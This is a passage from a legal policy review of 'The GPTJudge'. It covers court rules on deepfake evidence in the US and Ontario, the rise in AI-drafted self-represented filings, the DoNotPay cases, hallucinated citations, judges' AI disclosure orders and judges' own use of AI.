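It is less clear how much the first stage would filter out. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if good fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking beyond the picture or sound, for instance at where the file came from on a device. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might meet the requirement just by swearing he was not the person in the video. If so, Ben could swear he never threw a punch, and Ana would have to persuade the judge.

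The committee's draft note would make that harder than it should be. According to the note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second stage, because a deepfake can fool such a witness. That is true of someone who only recognises a face or a voice, but Ana's friend says she filmed the fight herself, and a judge who believes her has much less reason to doubt the video.

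On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the draft for comment. Some members argued that courts had long handled forgeries under the existing rules, and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. The Justice Department feared that a rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to keep hiring experts. The federal public defender wanted to publish the draft. Furman thought AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and persuasive to jurors, but he proposed first hearing from technologists and litigators in the autumn. Only 15 judges in the Federal Judicial Center's survey had reported a deepfake challenge, so the committee kept the draft in reserve.

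Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to acknowledged AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a facial-recognition match presented by someone who only ran the program. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received mixed comments. In May 2026 it revised the proposal but held it back for further study.

At the same meeting, the committee voted to seek public comment on a new version of Rule 104(b) that omits "conditional relevance", the concept the article's argument depends on. The low standard for authenticity would remain because Rule 901 contains it separately.

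The October panel has not led to a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. On the usual timetable, a deepfake rule could not now take effect before December 2029.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario, where three of the article's four authors lived when they wrote it, is closer to adopting rules. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent two drafts to the province's attorney general, and the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised wording in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). One draft covers evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated. Under it, a court could require the proponent to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the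 prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. Because lawyers' prompts may be privileged, judges would not have to order their disclosure, but could refuse the evidence if a party withheld the prompts.

The other draft would make material presumptively inadmissible once a court finds that it is undisclosed AI-generated content. The judge would then normally keep it from jurors, which addresses the fear that they cannot forget a fake. But the presumption starts only after the court has made its finding, so it would not help a judge decide whether Ana's video is real. Depending on the final wording, it could also apply to honest material, such as a genuine recording that someone had cleaned up with AI without disclosing it.

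The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance for judges is more cautious. As Lee (2026) summarises it in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the guidance relies on existing law, including authentication and cross-examination. Judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but they should not dismiss it out of hand either. One of the guidance's examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The first stage of the American draft would lead to the same result.

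## Generative AI used by litigants, lawyers and judges

People can use generative AI to write lawsuits as well as to fake evidence. Most parties in civil cases in American state and local courts have no lawyer. They can ask a chatbot which legal claims fit their situation, what they would have to prove, and how to word a complaint for their local court. Grossman and colleagues call this "undoubtedly a welcome development".

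But a malicious litigant could also file dozens of duplicate lawsuits around the country at once, perhaps citing cases that do not exist. Debt collectors could file even more suits. Grossman and colleagues drew on a *WIRED* article by Keith Porcaro to describe how collection agencies file thousands of small, poorly documented cases and hope the defendants won't turn up. Many courts then grant the judgment without checking that the agency owns the debt, and the agency can take the money from the debtor's wages. Grossman and colleagues feared that courts would be overwhelmed like *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that had to stop taking submissions in 2023 after a flood of AI-written stories.

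### DoNotPay

"The GPTJudge" uses DoNotPay as its example of a self-help tool. The app began in 2015 by helping people fight parking tickets and later called itself "The World's First Robot Lawyer". In March 2023 a customer, Jonathan Faridian, sued the company in San Francisco for practising law without a licence. The case moved to federal court, where the two sides settled in principle without giving details, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' DoNotPay reaches settlement in suit*. LawSites' *In Case of Real Lawyers Against a Robot Lawyer* (2023) reports on two other suits against the company. A judge dismissed one, brought by a law firm, and the plaintiff dropped the other after the judge sent it to arbitration.

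The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, had more success by examining whether the product worked as advertised. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had no attorneys check the output. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved on 16 January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order covers what the company tells customers, and nobody ever ruled on Faridian's claim that the software was practising law.

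### More lawsuits without lawyers

Federal courts now receive far more cases from people who represent themselves. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that, excluding prisoners' petitions, these cases averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, about 11% of civil filings. In fiscal 2025 there were 41,490, or 16.8%. Courts had received another 29,323 in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Nearly all the growth comes from plaintiffs. It is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. The share in fields such as patents and product liability has barely moved.

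Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that hardship could explain the rise just as well. Filings started climbing in 2021, before ChatGPT, as households fell behind on their debts, and in 2025 federal agencies cut back their consumer and civil rights enforcement. The response also says the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found no such jump, with the share staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades before the recent rise. If the 2008 recession did not cause such a jump, hardship alone is a weak explanation for the recent one.

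Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, also used prisoners as a comparison group. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after they allowed for an earlier trend. The comparison rules out causes that affect both groups equally, but not credit-card debt, which is mostly a problem for people outside prison.

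The complaints themselves provide more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, some written by lawyers and some not. It flagged 18% of those from early 2026, but only one of the 800 from before 2023. That is one mistake in 800 pieces of legal writing, a kind of text that Georgetown Law criticizes the detector's published test for leaving out. It is harder to know how much AI text the detector misses. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings already known to contain AI errors, and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the county's 2026 complaints. These findings show that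 many people draft with AI, though some of them would have sued without it.

Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 by mid-2025, and dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Clear wins stayed below 1% of these cases. Levy told the legal news service MLex that the effect on access to justice was "sort of unclear" (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

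Courts have more to read, but self-represented cases took no longer to finish. By mid-2025, these cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. (A docket entry is any filing, order or other event in a case.) Part of the increase comes from the average self-represented case having more entries, up from 16.9 to 23.3. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5.

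Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI drafting in self-represented plaintiffs' complaints and found that the flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers. These complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. An inexperienced plaintiff with a polished but weak complaint therefore seems more typical than a vexatious serial filer.

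Federal figures can't show whether the warning about debt collectors is right, because collectors mostly sue in state courts and through lawyers. Georgetown Law cites studies showing that corporate filers in state courts use AI too, particularly in debt cases. In principle, a debtor could use the same chatbot to write an answer to the lawsuit and avoid losing by default. There is no sign of this in federal court, where cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896.

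### Invented citations

The authors' copy of "The GPTJudge" is dated 23 May 2023. Four days later, the *New York Times* reported on *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT for research and the resulting brief cited six decisions that did not exist. The judge sanctioned two lawyers that June.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests.

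The database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so the real number is higher. The fall is still encouraging, because it came while AI drafting appeared to be spreading. Fake cases are also the easiest AI mistake to catch. Hicks warns about arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a judge may never realise that a chatbot wrote one.

### Must lawyers disclose that they used AI?

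Within three days of the *Times* story on *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr of Texas required everyone appearing before him to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. Other judges followed in June. Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required parties to disclose any use of AI, generative or not, and Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required them to disclose which tool they had used and how.

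In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) thought that court orders requiring such disclosure and certification did more harm than good. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. A lawyer who files invented cases breaks that rule, along with professional duties of competence and honesty to the court. They argued that if the penalties for these violations don't deter someone, one judge's order is unlikely to.

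Grossman, Grimm and Brown also found the orders vague and inconsistent. Baylson's wording could cover Grammarly, or a legal database with an AI search feature that carries no risk of fake citations. Requiring lawyers to explain how they used a tool can reveal their legal strategy. A lawyer who appears before several judges must also track each one's requirements, which may discourage her from using tools that would save her clients money. They preferred public warnings, or court-wide rules adopted after public comment. They made an exception for self-represented litigants, saying courts could ask them to disclose AI help, much as some bar ethics committees require disclosure when a lawyer has secretly helped write a filing.

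There is a reasonable case for the orders, however. Rule 11 applied to the lawyers in *Mata* and did not stop them. Sanctions come only after an opponent and a judge have wasted time looking for imaginary cases, but a certificate reminds people to check before they file. Many people without lawyers have never heard of Rule 11. Some orders also cover matters the rule leaves out. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, for instance, wanted an assurance that nobody had entered confidential business information into a chatbot.

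The argument for certification is much stronger than the one for disclosure. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work. If nearly every brief carries the same disclosure, the judge learns nothing from it. A certificate that a person has read every cited case is useful whatever software the lawyer used, and it avoids arguments about what counts as AI.

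Courts have not settled on one approach. Federal trial judges across the country and some state judges have issued standing orders, many of which require both disclosure and certification, according to Browning (2025). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certification rule but dropped it in 2024. That year the Third and Ninth Circuits set up committees to consider rules, according to Maryland Appellate Blog's *The AI Apocalypse Has Likely Already Hit Maryland’s Appellate Courts* (2024). In New York, a bill on the subject has met the same objection Grossman, Grimm and Brown raised. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* lists six ways existing rules would already deal with a brief like the one in *Mata*.

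### Judges who consult ChatGPT

By May 2023, at least three judges had admitted asking ChatGPT questions close to what they had to decide in a case. One, in Colombia, asked whether an autistic child's insurance should cover all the costs of his treatment, and ChatGPT's answer matched the judge's ruling. Another asked whether unusual cruelty in an assault and murder should count against bail. The third asked whether journalists had any "legitimate public interest" in posting photos of a woman's body without her consent.

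Grossman and colleagues raised several objections to judges using AI but did not sort them by task. It makes a big difference whether a judge is looking up the law, drafting an opinion or deciding who wins.

"The GPTJudge" begins with the fact that ChatGPT can answer the same question differently at different times and can invent citations. Invented citations are a danger in research and drafting, though a clerk can catch them by looking up each case. Inconsistent answers matter most when judges use the model to decide cases, since two people in the same position could get opposite rulings. Better models weaken both objections, but a model that always gives the same answer may always be wrong, making it reliable but not valid in the article's terms.

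ChatGPT had also learned from an unknown set of internet data that ended in 2021. It would therefore miss recent cases in legal research, a problem that tools searching up-to-date legal databases have largely solved. The training data remains secret, however capable the model is. That matters little when a judge only wants a list of cases to read, but it matters a lot if the model recommends denying bail, because the defendant cannot examine the basis for the recommendation.

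Article III of the US Constitution gives the federal judicial power to courts and their judges, which is an objection to AI deciding federal cases however good it becomes. The objection doesn't apply to other uses of AI or to state courts. Grossman and colleagues thought a judge might have a problem merely by describing a case to a chatbot and asking for the correct outcome. That seems too strict, since judges already ask their law clerks what they think, and this doesn't make the clerks judges. A judge does have a problem if they adopt the chatbot's answer without thinking it through.

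Rule 2.9(C) of the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct says a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently", but it doesn't restrict legal research. In Ana's lawsuit over the fight, the judge could ask a chatbot which decisions discuss deepfakes, but not how easily someone could have faked her video. A judge who is only drafting can also break the rule if the model adds a detail that neither side put in evidence. Newer models make the rule easier to break because many search the web and may return facts about the parties that the judge didn't ask for.

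Finally, a chatbot may suggest an argument to the judge that neither Ana nor Ben made, and the loser may get no chance to answer it. This can happen in research, drafting or deciding. The problem is old, since judges have always found cases the lawyers missed. The judge can tell both sides about the new point and invite written arguments. A better model would find more such points, so judges would need to do this more often.

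### What federal judges have done since

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. The article's constitutional objection does not apply to most of these uses.

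Only 22% of the sample replied, and judges who use AI may have been more likely to reply. If none of the judges who didn't reply had used it, about 13% of the sample would have. The replies are more useful as evidence of how little judges agree. A third of respondents permit or encourage AI in their chambers, about a fifth formally prohibit it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration offered no training.

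A formal ban on AI does not always work. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other errors. They later told Senator Charles Grassley that their staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity to help with a draft. Both rulings went out before the usual checks. Even research and drafting, the uses that look safest, led to errors because nobody had compared the text with its sources.

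The federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described its main points in a letter to Grassley: judges should not delegate decisions to AI, should verify everything it produces, and should consider whether to disclose their use of it. Shah and Levy write that judicial guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI, but the letter describes no such ban and says the guidance allows experiments.

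The guidance also recommends "extreme caution", a phrase Grossman and colleagues had used two years earlier for judges' use of generative AI in general, until ethics opinions had developed. The guidance stresses it especially for novel legal questions, which makes more sense because a judge has few earlier rulings to check the answer against.

Grossman and colleagues end with a much bolder forecast, that judges might use AI to decide cases once engineers have solved "problems involving inaccuracy and bias", and that AI might one day replace judges. This overlooks their own strongest objections. A perfectly accurate model would still not be a judge under Article III, and the parties would still need a chance to respond to its output.

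Grossman and Grimm were more cautious in Judicature's *AI in the Courts* (2024). They accepted that a judge or clerk could use AI for a first search for relevant law, followed by independent research and personal consideration of the facts. They urged restraint in using AI to draft and decide until the tools were more trustworthy, and said it should assist judges, not replace them. They saw benefits in online systems for deciding small claims, housing and traffic cases, where delay can do as much harm as a wrong answer. Cary Coglianese, a law professor interviewed alongside them, wanted courts to compare AI with the human judges they have, who also make mistakes. He thought the constitutional right to a fair procedure might someday require AI if it proved more accurate.

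The growth in filings may push courts toward using AI. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use it to keep up, or even creating a new lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly by AI. Grossman and colleagues had imagined something similar, an AI clerk that filters out junk claims. But rejecting a claim means deciding it, and the plaintiffs most likely to face this filter are those without a lawyer to object.
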